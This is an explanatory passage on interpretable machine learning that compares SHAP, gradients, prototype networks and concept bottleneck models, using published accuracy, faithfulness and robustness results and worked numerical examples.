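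The problem affects real uses of SHAP. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the estimated survival benefit. A near-zero Shapley value alone can't justify that conclusion.

In experiments with neural networks trained on real data, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at identifying the direction of a feature's effect and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. LIME and plain gradients, which measure the model's slope at the input, could do better on simple tabular data. No method did much better than guessing on images, but that test treated single pixels as features, so it doesn't show whether a heat map can find a watermark that covers many pixels.

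The researchers found the right answers by changing one feature in 20 copies of each input and running the model on them. A developer can answer this question the same way, without SHAP. Testing combinations of features takes many more runs.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general. These results are compatible because the range over which the gradient is reliable can be so small that no other applicant falls within it.

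### When explanation methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used post-hoc methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees looked for differences in the top features, their order and their signs. All but one thought the scores themselves were not directly comparable between methods.

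The researchers then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods placed fewer than 10 percent of the top 11 words in the same position. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely about which regions mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90. For individual pixels, the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an input, was only 0.001.

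Two explanation methods can disagree, even in sign, without either being wrong. Suppose a model's output is twice an applicant's income in units of $10,000, and the average income is 5. For an applicant with an income of 3, the gradient is +2, because earning more would raise the output. The SHAP score is 2 × (3 − 5) = −4, because the applicant earns less than average.

Some of the disagreement that Krishna and colleagues found fits this explanation. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which both measure slopes, agreed strongly on the COMPAS data. So did Integrated Gradients and a method that multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. But each pair disagreed strongly with the other.

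Approximation errors may also contribute to disagreement between explanation methods. Disagreement for neural networks was similar to or greater than that for logistic regression. The researchers suggest that complex models are harder to approximate, so different methods may go wrong in different ways. If two methods estimate the same quantity and get different results, at least one is wrong. But agreement doesn't prove they are right, since both can make the same error.

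When explanations disagree, people often have no good way to choose between them. In an online study, 86 percent of responses showed participants either using an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or not knowing how to resolve the disagreement. One interviewed data scientist had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against denial in another, and said that only the first explanation made the prediction trustworthy. That judgement rests on plausibility, but if the model had learned to treat bankruptcy as a good sign, the explanation that seemed wrong would have revealed the fault.

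*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree more. This could produce a model that is easier to explain, but agreement alone wouldn't show that the explanations are faithful. When the methods measure different things, a developer can instead choose the one that measures what they need to know. To find out whether more income would help the applicant in the example, they should use the gradient for a small raise and run the model again for a large one.

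## How prototype networks classify by resemblance to training examples

SHAP, LIME and gradients can explain the same prediction differently, partly because the model doesn't use any of their scores to make it. A prototype network makes its predictions using the same scores that appear in its explanations, which measure how similar parts of a new image are to its prototypes. Chen, Li, Rudin and colleagues (2018) introduced the best-known design, the prototypical part network (ProtoPNet), in *This Looks Like That*. They tested it mainly on CUB-200-2011, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species.

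### From photograph to class score

ProtoPNet begins with a backbone, an ordinary image network without its final classification layers. The backbone turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a feature map, a grid of seven by seven patches. Each patch is a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers describing what the backbone has detected around the corresponding place in the photograph.

A prototype is another list of the same length. ProtoPNet has ten for each species, or 2,000 in total, and compares every prototype with all 49 patches. The squared distance d² between a prototype and a patch is the sum of the squared differences between their numbers. ProtoPNet converts it into a similarity:

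similarity = log[(d² + 1) / (d² + ε)]

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. With ε = 0.0001, a squared distance of 0.1 gives a similarity of log(1.1/0.1001) = 2.40, and a squared distance of 1 gives log(2/1.0001) = 0.69. An exact match gives the maximum, 9.21. For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities.

The last layer multiplies each of these similarities by a weight and adds up the results for each species. Chen and colleagues show the calculation for a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker:

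| Prototype of the red-bellied woodpecker | Similarity | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 6.499 | 1.180 | 7.669 |
| Wing | 4.392 | 1.127 | 4.950 |
| Third prototype | 3.890 | 1.108 | 4.310 |
| All others together | | | 15.807 |
| **Total** | | | **32.736** |

The same photograph scored only 16.886 points for the red-cockaded woodpecker, whose closest prototype had a similarity of 2.452. The network predicts the species with the most points.

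### Three stages of training

ProtoPNet needs only the species label for each training photograph, so nobody has to mark heads or wings. The first training stage adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together, while the last layer's weights stay at 1 between a prototype and its own species and at −0.5 between a prototype and every other species. Training minimises the classification error plus two further terms. The first is smaller when each photograph has at least one patch close to a prototype of its own species. The second is smaller when all of a photograph's patches are far from the prototypes of other species, which discourages prototypes that represent something many species share.

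The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same species. Before projection, a prototype can be any list of numbers, and there may be no image that produces it. Afterwards, the developers can show users the matching patch. An earlier design by Li and co-authors used an extra network to draw each prototype, but the drawings weren't realistic when the training data were natural photographs. Chen and colleagues prove that projection leaves a correct prediction unchanged if the prototypes move only a little and the winning species leads by a wide enough margin.

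The third stage changes only the weights of the last layer. A penalty pushes the negative weights towards zero, so the network relies less on reasoning by elimination, such as classifying an image as species A because it doesn't look like species B.

### Shared prototypes, sparse scores and transformers

Giving each species ten separate prototypes produces many near-duplicates, because related species share parts. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 papers, describes several attempts to reduce the number of prototypes. A smaller set is easier to read but lets the model represent fewer distinct parts, and no one knows how to find the best number.

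ProtoPool lets species share prototypes. Each species has a fixed number of slots, and training gradually assigns a prototype from a common pool to each slot. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, used 205 prototypes for ProtoPool on the bird photographs, compared with 2,000 for ProtoPNet. ProtoPool also scores a prototype by its highest similarity minus its average similarity over the whole photograph, which favours prototypes that match one small area.

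PIP-Net treats each number describing an image patch as the strength of one prototype, rather than keeping separate prototype lists. It makes these numbers sum to 1, which encourages each patch to match a single prototype. During training, it processes two altered copies of the same image, and the loss is lower when corresponding patches are assigned to the same prototype. Its last layer has no negative weights, and training pushes most weights to zero. An image that matches no prototype gets a low score for every class, so PIP-Net can abstain from choosing one.

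ProtoViT replaces the convolutional backbone with a vision transformer, a network in which every image patch can exchange information with every other patch. Each prototype can combine up to four patches. The network adds their cosine similarities, each between −1 and 1, so the total lies between −4 and 4.

ProtoFM uses a large pretrained vision model, such as DINOv2, as its backbone and leaves it unchanged. In *Tell me why*, Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2025) trained only about a million additional parameters. Their bird model has 74 prototypes and uses about six per prediction. They omit projection and illustrate each prototype with several of the closest training patches, because they consider this closer to how people form concepts.

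### Accuracy with and without prototypes

The fairest test of what prototypes cost compares a prototype network with an ordinary classifier that has the same backbone. The figures for ProtoPNet come from Chen and colleagues and those for ProtoFM from Turbé and colleagues:

| Backbone | Images | Prototype network | Accuracy with prototypes | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | birds | ProtoPNet | 78.0% | 75.1% |
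| DenseNet-121 | birds | ProtoPNet | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| ResNet-34 | birds | ProtoPNet | 79.2% | 82.3% |
| ResNet-152 | birds | ProtoPNet | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| DINOv2 | birds | ProtoFM | 86.3% | 89.6% |
| DINOv2 | car models | ProtoFM | 92.4% | 88.2% |

The loss is at most 3.5 percentage points, and sometimes there is a gain. The gain on cars may not come from prototypes, since ProtoFM trains extra layers that the ordinary classifier lacks. On chest X-rays, where Turbé and colleagues used a specialised medical backbone, ProtoFM had an AUROC of 86.1 for detecting pneumonia and the ordinary classifier had 88.4. The AUROC is the percentage of random pairs of one sick and one healthy patient in which the model gives the sick patient the higher score.

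Much of the improvement since the first ProtoPNet comes from better backbones. In *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025) retrained the original ProtoPNet design with DINOv2 and reached about 88 percent accuracy on birds. Newer designs with the same backbone reached 90 to 91 percent, slightly above the 89.6 percent for DINOv2 without prototypes. But the newer designs also trained additional backbone layers, so the comparison doesn't show that prototypes improve accuracy.

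### What the sum shows and what the pictures leave out

The sum of similarities is faithful by construction because it is the score that the network uses. Anyone can check the addition that gives the woodpecker its 32.736 points.

The guarantee covers the full list of prototypes, but users usually see only three or four. In the woodpecker example, the three prototypes in the table contribute 52 percent of the points. Turbé and colleagues report that the displayed prototypes often contribute less than half of the score. On a dataset of artificial birds, ProtoViT used an average of 504 prototypes per prediction. Turbé and colleagues propose printing the share of the score that comes from the displayed prototypes.

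The sum also doesn't show which pixels produced a similarity. To illustrate a prototype, ProtoPNet enlarges its seven-by-seven grid of similarities to the size of the photograph and draws the smallest rectangle that contains the 5 percent of pixels with the highest similarity. This assumes each patch describes only the pixels directly beneath it, but the layers of a convolutional network combine neighbouring areas, so a patch in the final feature map can depend on pixels far outside the rectangle. In a vision transformer, it can depend on the whole image.

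Sacha and co-authors tested this in 2023 by altering pixels outside the rectangle. If the rectangle contains everything that matters, neither the similarity nor the rectangle's position should change much. Two of their measures, as Schlinge and colleagues define them, are:

- Similarity change = |s − s′| / s, where s and s′ are the prototype's similarities before and after the alteration.
- Location change = 1 − (area shared by the old and new rectangles) / (area covered by either).

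If noise outside the rectangle lowered a similarity from 4 to 3, for example, that 25 percent drop would mean the rectangle had left out something that mattered. Turbé and colleagues found that prototype networks tend to misplace the regions important for the prediction.

Schlinge and colleagues drew the pictures with a better method, Prototypical Relevance Propagation, which traces a similarity back through the layers of the network to the pixels. They then tested the pictures by adding mild noise outside the highlighted area. The pictures were most reliable for PIP-Net, while ProtoPNet's prototypes still depended on broader areas than the pictures showed. ProtoFM addresses the same problem with a backbone such as DINOv2, whose training encourages each patch to describe its own part of the image.

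Even a correctly placed rectangle doesn't show why the network treats two patches as similar. If it matches one striped wing with another, the reason could be the stripes, the colour or the shape. Elhadri and colleagues show prototypes from a model of house prices in which each rectangle covers several elements of a neighbourhood, so a viewer can't tell which one matters. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) proposes altering properties such as colour and measuring how much the similarity changes. Another approach is to show several matching patches for each prototype, but Elhadri and colleagues say users must still infer the common feature. A design called LucidPPN separates colour from other features but, according to Elhadri and colleagues, doesn't separate shape from texture.

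### Noise and compression

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested whether ProtoPNet gives two patches a high similarity score exactly when they look similar to people. They trained ProtoPNets with three backbones on the bird photographs and found that some patches with high scores look different to people, and some that look similar to people get low scores.

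The first experiment added noise to a photograph to make a prototype match a different place in it. The noise changed each pixel by at most 8 steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, which people can't see. In one case, a prototype of a bird's head originally matched the head of the bird in the photograph. With the noise, it matched the stomach even more strongly, although the network still predicted the right species.

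They tried this on 200 correctly classified photographs with two of the backbones, counting an attempt as successful if at least one of the five strongest prototypes moved. It succeeded for 99.5 percent of photographs with ResNet-18 and 93 percent with ResNet-34. Training the networks on deliberately disturbed images reduced these figures to 34 and 27 percent, but it also reduced accuracy on normal photographs from 75.8 to 56.3 percent with ResNet-18 and from 79.6 to 58.8 percent with ResNet-34.

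The second experiment needed no attacker. Hoffmann and colleagues applied strong JPEG compression to the training photographs of 100 randomly chosen species and left the other 100 species alone. This could happen by accident if a developer collected photographs from two sources. The traces of compression, which people hardly notice, narrowed the choice to half of the species and so became a shortcut:

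| Backbone | Accuracy with the same species compressed in the test | Accuracy on the original test photographs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% |

Accuracy on the species that the networks had learned from compressed photographs fell to between 9 and 18 percent, assuming that accuracy on the other 100 species stayed the same. The similarity scores of the strongest prototypes also dropped sharply when the researchers removed the compression.

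The explanations did not reveal this shortcut. They matched one bird part with another, as a sound classifier's explanations would. A ProtoPNet that relied on the horse watermark might have displayed the watermark as a prototype, and a developer could have recognised it. Compression has no such visible part, so to find it a developer has to suspect it and compare the two versions of a photograph, as Hoffmann and colleagues did.

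The shortcut is easy to correct for once someone knows about it. The researchers retrained the networks with a 50 percent chance of compressing each training image, whatever its species. Accuracy on the original photographs was then 76 to 78 percent, close to that of ProtoPNets trained without compressed images. Compression still affected the similarities, but much less than before.

### Birds that match cars

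Someone who controls the model can also make its prototypes meaningless. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) repeated the projection stage of a ProtoViT bird classifier with photographs of cars. Assigning the cars to bird species at random gave poor results, so they searched for the car patches closest to the existing prototypes. The manipulated model classified birds with 85 percent accuracy, about the same as an ordinary ProtoViT, but its explanations compared parts of birds with parts of cars.

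The sum of similarities was still correct. A car patch can replace a bird patch because the network uses only the numbers its backbone computes from each patch, and these can be close even when the patches look nothing alike. So although projection gives every prototype a picture, that picture may not explain anything. Anyone who saw the full source photographs would notice the cars, but Baniecki and Biecek warn that small patches could hide the manipulation, since people tend to see the resemblance they expect.

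Their second attack used a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model change its prediction whenever an image contains a particular mark. They built backdoors into a PIP-Net that classified skin lesions as benign or malignant with 85 percent accuracy. In the simplest version, one prototype highlighted the mark, so a doctor or developer could have discovered the attack. In a disguised version, the prediction changed but the explanation stayed the same. A third version, the "red herring", also changed the explanation to give a misleading reason for the new prediction.

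Both attacks assume full access to the model, and the backdoor also requires influence over its training. A developer checking their own model for faults doesn't usually face such an attacker, but an outside auditor who receives a finished model might, as with the attacks that hide a biased model from SHAP. Baniecki and Biecek suggest that concept bottleneck models offer some defence.

### Background prototypes and inconsistent parts

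Prototype networks also develop poor prototypes without any interference. Schlinge and colleagues compared ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net on four datasets, using the same backbone and 22 measures of explanation quality. The datasets included birds, cars and NICO, a set of animal photographs that they split so that the training and test backgrounds differed. They also tested a ProtoPNet from which they had pruned suspected background prototypes using Chen and colleagues' method, which looks for prototypes whose nearest training patches come from several classes.

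| Network | Accuracy: birds | Accuracy: cars | Accuracy: NICO | Bird prototypes in the model | Active per bird photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 70.2% | 82.6% | 90.0% | 2,000 | 1,348 |
| ProtoPNet, pruned | 69.1% | 81.8% | 90.2% | 1,892 | 1,262 |
| ProtoPool | 67.3% | 83.3% | 89.9% | 205 | 168 |
| PIP-Net | 74.0% | 85.8% | 91.4% | 858 | 68 |

A prototype counts as active here if its similarity is more than a tenth of the highest similarity. By this measure, ProtoPNet's explanation for a single bird has over a thousand active prototypes. PIP-Net's explanations have far fewer, and it was also the most accurate network on the fourth dataset, where the task was to predict 49 visible attributes of animals.

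Pruning removed about 5 percent of ProtoPNet's bird prototypes but left the share of background in the pictures almost unchanged. Accuracy on birds was 1.1 percentage points lower after pruning, which Schlinge and colleagues interpret as a sign that the background prototypes had contributed to predictions. The evidence for this is weak because the difference is smaller than the variation between training runs.

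ProtoPool's bird prototypes covered the most background because the method shares prototypes between species, and sky and foliage appear behind many of them. Backgrounds were more of a problem for PIP-Net in the two sets of animal photographs. One remedy is to have people inspect the prototypes and remove those that show background.

In all three networks, a prototype often matched different body parts in different photographs. It could seem to represent one clear feature in a single picture while the nearest training image showed something else. On the attribute dataset, Schlinge and colleagues could hardly guess even concepts such as a zebra's stripes.

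Some of these weaknesses may come from the test conditions. To treat the networks equally, the researchers used shorter patch descriptions for ProtoPNet and ProtoPool than the original studies, and a coarser grid for PIP-Net. Accuracy on birds and cars was about 5 to 10 percentage points below the original results. But Zhu and colleagues found similar problems with the much stronger DINOv2 backbone. They measured consistency, which is whether a prototype matches the same body part across photographs, and distinctiveness, which is high when a species' prototypes highlight different areas. With five prototypes per species, the results for birds in percent were:

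| Network | Accuracy | Consistency | Distinctiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 88.2 | 1.3 | 12.0 |
| ProtoPool | 89.9 | 29.3 | 89.6 |
| TesNet | 90.4 | 58.6 | 81.9 |
| EvalProtoPNet | 90.1 | 67.8 | 72.1 |
| Zhu and colleagues' network | 90.8 | 66.4 | 94.5 |

Accuracy varies by less than three percentage points, while consistency ranges from almost zero to about two thirds, so a developer can't infer from high accuracy that the prototypes are meaningful. TesNet improves on ProtoPNet by requiring the prototypes of a species to differ from one another, and EvalProtoPNet adds components designed to make prototypes consistent.

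Zhu and colleagues address this problem by finding the prototypes through clustering. They first discard background patches, then sort the remaining patches of each species into groups of roughly equal size and use the average of each group as a prototype. They then adjust the backbone while keeping the prototypes fixed. When they did not discard the background patches, consistency fell from 66 to 28 percent and accuracy from 91 to 64 percent.

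Fixed patches may also not match the shape of the parts that people recognise. Alehdaghi, Cruz and colleagues (2025) propose PCMNet in *Beyond Patches*. It learns larger regions, such as a car's grille or fenders, and groups their features into concepts. They report that its explanations are more robust than those of patch-based networks when objects are partly hidden. However, PCMNet also adds features from outside these regions directly to the class score, so its prototypes explain only part of the prediction.

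Consistent prototypes can still be unfaithful. In Turbé and colleagues' tests, PIP-Net's prototypes were more consistent than those of ProtoFM and ProtoViT, but often failed to highlight the features the model used to tell the classes apart.

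## How concept bottleneck models predict through named attributes

A concept bottleneck model predicts the class from scores for named attributes, called concepts, unlike a prototype network, whose prototypes have no names. Researchers had built concept bottleneck models for faces and animals by 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea with a method that can turn almost any neural network design into a concept bottleneck model.

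### The concept encoder and the label predictor

In a concept bottleneck model, a concept encoder g turns an input x into one score per concept, and a label predictor f turns those scores into a prediction, f(g(x)). The input can affect the prediction only through the concept scores. The encoder is usually a large neural network that people cannot interpret, while the label predictor is small, often a single weighted sum. To build such a model, Koh and colleagues resize one layer of a network so that it has one unit per concept, then train each unit to match its concept.

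Training requires the true concept values c of each example as well as its label y. If L_C measures the error in the concepts and L_Y the error in the label, there are three ways to train the two parts:

- Independent: g minimises the sum of L_C(g(x), c) over the training examples, and f separately minimises the sum of L_Y(f(c), y).
- Sequential: g minimises the same concept loss. Then g stays fixed while f minimises the sum of L_Y(f(g(x)), y).
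- Joint: f and g together minimise the sum of L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λL_C(g(x), c).

In independent training, the label predictor learns from true concept values, although it will later receive the encoder's imperfect scores. In sequential training, it learns from those scores, so if the encoder often misses striped wings, the label predictor can give that concept less weight. Joint training also lets the label loss change the encoder. As λ, the weight on the concept loss, approaches 0, the model becomes an ordinary network, while a very large λ has the same effect as sequential training.

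*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) states that joint training gives the best label accuracy, independent training gives the best concept accuracy, and sequential training combines the drawbacks of both. The last claim is too harsh, because sequential training produces the same concept encoder as independent training.

### The original results on knees and birds

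Koh and colleagues tested the design on 36,369 knee X-rays and on the bird photographs that Chen and colleagues used for ProtoPNet. The knee models had to grade the severity of osteoarthritis from 0 to 3, using ten concepts that radiologists also use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The bird models had to name the species from 112 yes/no attributes, such as wing colour.

| Training | Knee grade, root mean square error | Bird species, error | Bird attributes, error |
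|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The concept models graded knees at least as well as the ordinary network, and the sequential version matched it with about a quarter of the X-rays. On birds, the best concept model's error rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than the ordinary network's. The ordinary network doesn't output attributes, so the researchers measured its attribute error by training simple classifiers afterwards to predict each attribute from its internal numbers.

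Because the original attribute labels for birds were noisy, Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the attributes that most birds of that species had. An encoder could therefore achieve the low attribute errors for birds by recognising the species and reproducing its usual attributes, even when a particular bird looked different.

In another experiment, Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto new backgrounds. They gave each species its own type of background in training, then reshuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7 percent of the test birds, while the concept models misclassified 48 to 50 percent. Many species share an attribute such as a black wing, so the attribute appeared against many backgrounds in training, which made the background less useful for predicting it. Koh and colleagues warn that other choices of concepts may not give this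 protection.

### Correcting a concept

A person who disagrees with a concept score can replace it and recompute the prediction, which researchers call an intervention. Suppose a model has to decide whether a photograph shows a zebra. The zebra is muddy, so its stripes are hard to make out and the model gives "striped chest" a score of only 0.2. The label predictor multiplies each score by a weight, adds the results and a constant of −2, and converts the total z into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−z):

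| Concept | Score | Weight | Contribution | Contribution after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hooves | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Striped chest | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Brown coat | 0.8 | −1 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Constant | | | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| **Total** | | | **−0.4** | **2.0** |
| **Probability of "zebra"** | | | **0.40** | **0.88** |

If a user notices the stripes and changes their value from 0.2 to 1, the probability rises from 0.40 to 0.88. The user doesn't have to know what a zebra is, so interventions are most useful where attributes are easier to recognise than classes. For example, a bird's wing colour is easier to recognise than its species.

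The correction is also a counterfactual expressed in concepts. If the score for "striped chest" had been 1, the model would have predicted "zebra". A smaller change would have been enough, since any score above 1/3 would bring the probability above 0.5. Reducing "brown coat" to 0 instead would also change the prediction to "zebra", with a probability of 0.60. People can read these counterfactuals easily, unlike faint changes to an image's pixels.

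Such a counterfactual describes a change inside the model, not in the world. Koh and colleagues give the example of a model that uses swelling to predict arthritis. Correcting a wrong swelling score can improve the prediction, but reducing the swelling itself might not affect the arthritis. Interventions are therefore useful to a doctor checking the model's predictions, but they don't show what a patient should do.

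Koh and colleagues simulated interventions by copying the correct values from the dataset. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. When they corrected all ten, independent training gave the lowest error because its label predictor had learned from true values. But in a joint model with a λ of only 0.01, corrections made the predictions slightly worse. The bird results are optimistic because the simulated expert never made a mistake. The expert also corrected related attributes together, such as all the possible wing colours.

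In the zebra example, correcting "striped chest" wouldn't change the score for "striped legs", although a person would expect the two to go together. Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, add to a trained concept model a component that estimates how the concepts vary together. If the covariance of two raw scores is half the variance of the first, raising the first by 4 raises the second by 2. On the bird photographs, the component improved accuracy from 67.4 to 68.4 percent before any corrections, and made corrections more effective. Training the component took about 12 minutes, compared with more than two hours for a similar model built from scratch.

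### Where concepts come from

Koh and colleagues used concept labels from people. Their 4,800 training photographs of birds, each labeled for 112 attributes, required more than half a million labels. Since 2023, many researchers have instead used label-free models, which get their concept labels from other AI models.

To build a label-free model, a developer asks a language model for visual features that distinguish the classes. A vision-language model then scores how well each description fits each training image. One such model, CLIP, is trained to turn images and texts into lists of numbers so that an image and its caption get similar lists. The similarity between an image's list and the list for "striped chest" is the concept score. Some designs train a concept encoder to reproduce these similarities, while others run CLIP on every new image and use the similarities directly. *VLG-CBM*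 (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) uses Grounding DINO, which also draws a box around the part of the image that matches the description.

Predefined concepts may be irrelevant or too coarse for the task. Engineers Ireland describes a method that instead extracts concepts a model has already learned and makes the model use them. Sparse autoencoders are a common tool for discovering concepts. They rewrite a network's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, where each entry is a candidate concept. A vision-language model can suggest names for the entries, but the developer can't choose the concepts in advance.

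*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) puts a sparse autoencoder inside an image classifier, so that later layers receive only a combination of the autoencoder's dictionary entries, which serve as concepts. Each layer multiplies its input by weights that depend on that input. Multiplying these weights together across layers gives each concept's exact contribution to the class score, and each pixel's contribution to the concept. In one photograph, a concept for the colour yellow contributed 4.3 percent of the score for "school bus". The contributions add up exactly to the score, but removing yellow could change it by more or less than 4.3 percent, because the weights would change too.

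### How often automatic labels are right

A label-free model's explanations make sense only if the automatic concept labels are correct. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Barbiero and colleagues, 2026) compares automatic labels with reference labels on three datasets: computer-generated shapes, celebrity faces and birds. A 2025 preprint of the study by Debole, Passerini and colleagues gives the average precision and recall. Precision falls when a model assigns wrong labels, and recall falls when it misses correct ones.

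| Labelling model | Shapes: precision / recall | Faces: precision / recall | Birds: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

Grounding DINO labelled the birds well but did poorly on the shapes, even though their concepts are as simple as "red" and "sphere". Debole and colleagues suspect that the artificial pictures differ too much from those in its training data. They left out larger vision-language models because these need so much computing power, so the table doesn't show how well newer models would do. Still, a developer can't assume that a labelling model that works on one kind of image will work on another.

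A label-free model can predict classes accurately from poor concept scores, so class accuracy doesn't show whether its explanations are right. *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) reported 76 percent accuracy for bird species but only 24 percent for the concepts. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) tested a label-free model that classified birds about as well as a model with full expert labels, with F1 scores of 0.67 and 0.69 respectively. But its concept scores had an AUROC of 45 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

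### Why random words can work

Srivastava and colleagues found that a concept layer can support accurate predictions even if its concepts are meaningless. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, using random strings such as "yeoxs" and words from a Wikipedia article on Roman law as concepts. Models with either set of concepts were more than 85 percent accurate on ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 categories.

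Tapli and colleagues trace the problem to label-free models in which both the concept encoder's last step and the label predictor are weighted sums. Suppose an image network summarises a photograph in two numbers, a and b, and the best score for "zebra" is 3a − b. Two random strings happen to have the concept scores a + b and a − b. The label predictor can give the first a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 2:

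1(a + b) + 2(a − b) = 3a − b

It has recovered the best score exactly, and the concepts' names made no difference. The same happens with hundreds of numbers if there are enough concepts with sufficiently different scores. Long concept lists therefore make it easier for a label-free model to be accurate without meaningful concepts. Srivastava and colleagues recommend using few concepts per prediction, which limits this effect.

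Tapli and colleagues add a step to the encoder that sets negative values to zero, so the two weighted sums no longer merge into one. With this change, replacing relevant concepts with random strings reduced accuracy on ImageNet100 by about 25 percentage points, to roughly 60 percent. Guessing would give 1 percent, so the meaningless concepts still carried much information about the images. Comparing a model with a version that uses random words is an easy way to test whether the concept names matter, and the researchers recommend it as standard practice.

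They also propose checking a list of concepts before training by measuring how evenly an image's similarity scores are spread over its 100 best-matching concepts. Their measure, entropy, reaches its maximum of 4.61 when all 100 match equally well. On ImageNet100, relevant concepts had an entropy of 3.66 and random strings 4.57. For birds the difference was much smaller, with 4.31 for the expert attributes and 4.49 for concepts from Roman law.

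### Converting a trained classifier

In 2023, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou introduced post-hoc concept bottleneck models, which reuse an already trained classifier. A developer runs pictures with and without stripes through the classifier and finds the direction in its internal numbers that best separates the two groups. A new picture's score for "stripes" is its position along that direction. If the classifier is built on CLIP, a text description can supply the direction instead. The developer then replaces the classifier's last layer with a new one that uses only the concept scores.

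The concept scores are a built-in explanation of the converted classifier, because its predictions depend on nothing else, but a post-hoc explanation of the original, which made its predictions without them. A hospital that switches to the converted classifier can use the scores to see how that classifier reaches a prediction. If the hospital keeps the original and uses the conversion only to explain it, Rudin's objection to imitation models applies, because the two can give the same diagnosis for different reasons. For example, if the original relies on a watermark and no listed concept describes one, the explanation will omit it.

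Some designs add unnamed units alongside the concepts to recover lost accuracy. The prediction then depends partly on these units, so the concept scores no longer fully explain even the converted classifier.

### The cost in accuracy

The loss of accuracy varies widely between tasks. Moreau and colleagues sorted news articles with photographs by topic, and Tapli and colleagues classified objects and scenes. Sved and Lu (2026), in *SHIFAMIND*, assigned 50 diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries, using 160 medical concepts such as fever and insulin. In percent, the results were:

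| Task | Concept model | Opaque model |
|---|---|---|
| News topics, accuracy | 98.1 | 98.5 |
| ImageNet100 with Perception Encoder, accuracy | 96.1 | 96.6 |
| ImageNet100 with ResNet-50, accuracy | 85.5 | 91.3 |
| Places365 with ResNet-50, accuracy | 35.4 | 47.3 |
| Diagnosis codes, average F1 | 16.4 | 71.1 |

In the three image comparisons, both models used the same image network, and the gap almost disappeared with the strongest network, Perception Encoder. With ResNet-50, changing the vision-language model that supplies the concept scores raised the concept model's accuracy on ImageNet100 from about 85.5 to 90.1 percent. Tapli and colleagues also trained the label predictor to imitate the opaque model's outputs, which added 3.2 percentage points on ImageNet100 and 1.8 on Places365.

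Sved and Lu attribute the much larger loss on diagnosis codes to compressing a long document into a few concept scores. The concept labels may also have contributed, because they came from a rule that searched the text for each term and skipped negated mentions. Their design, SHIFAMIND, scored 71.2 percent, but it makes its diagnoses from a much richer internal representation. A separate component computes the concept scores that clinicians can read, and the diagnosis doesn't use them. Correcting a score therefore wouldn't change the diagnosis, so these scores are closer to a post-hoc explanation than to a concept bottleneck.

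### The cost of expert labels

A small number of expert labels can improve on automatic ones. *Concepts Worth Having* describes a method that starts from the lists of numbers that a model such as CLIP computes for images. Experts label the concepts in a few images, and a statistical model called a Gaussian process estimates the concepts in the others, relying most on labelled images with similar lists. It also estimates its own uncertainty, which helps decide what the experts should label next. With 340 labelled images, the F1 scores for the concepts were:

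| Dataset | Share of images with expert labels | Best label-free model | 340 labelled images | All images labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 0.7% | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Faces | 1.4% | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Skin lesions | 4.8% | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Birds | 7.0% | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

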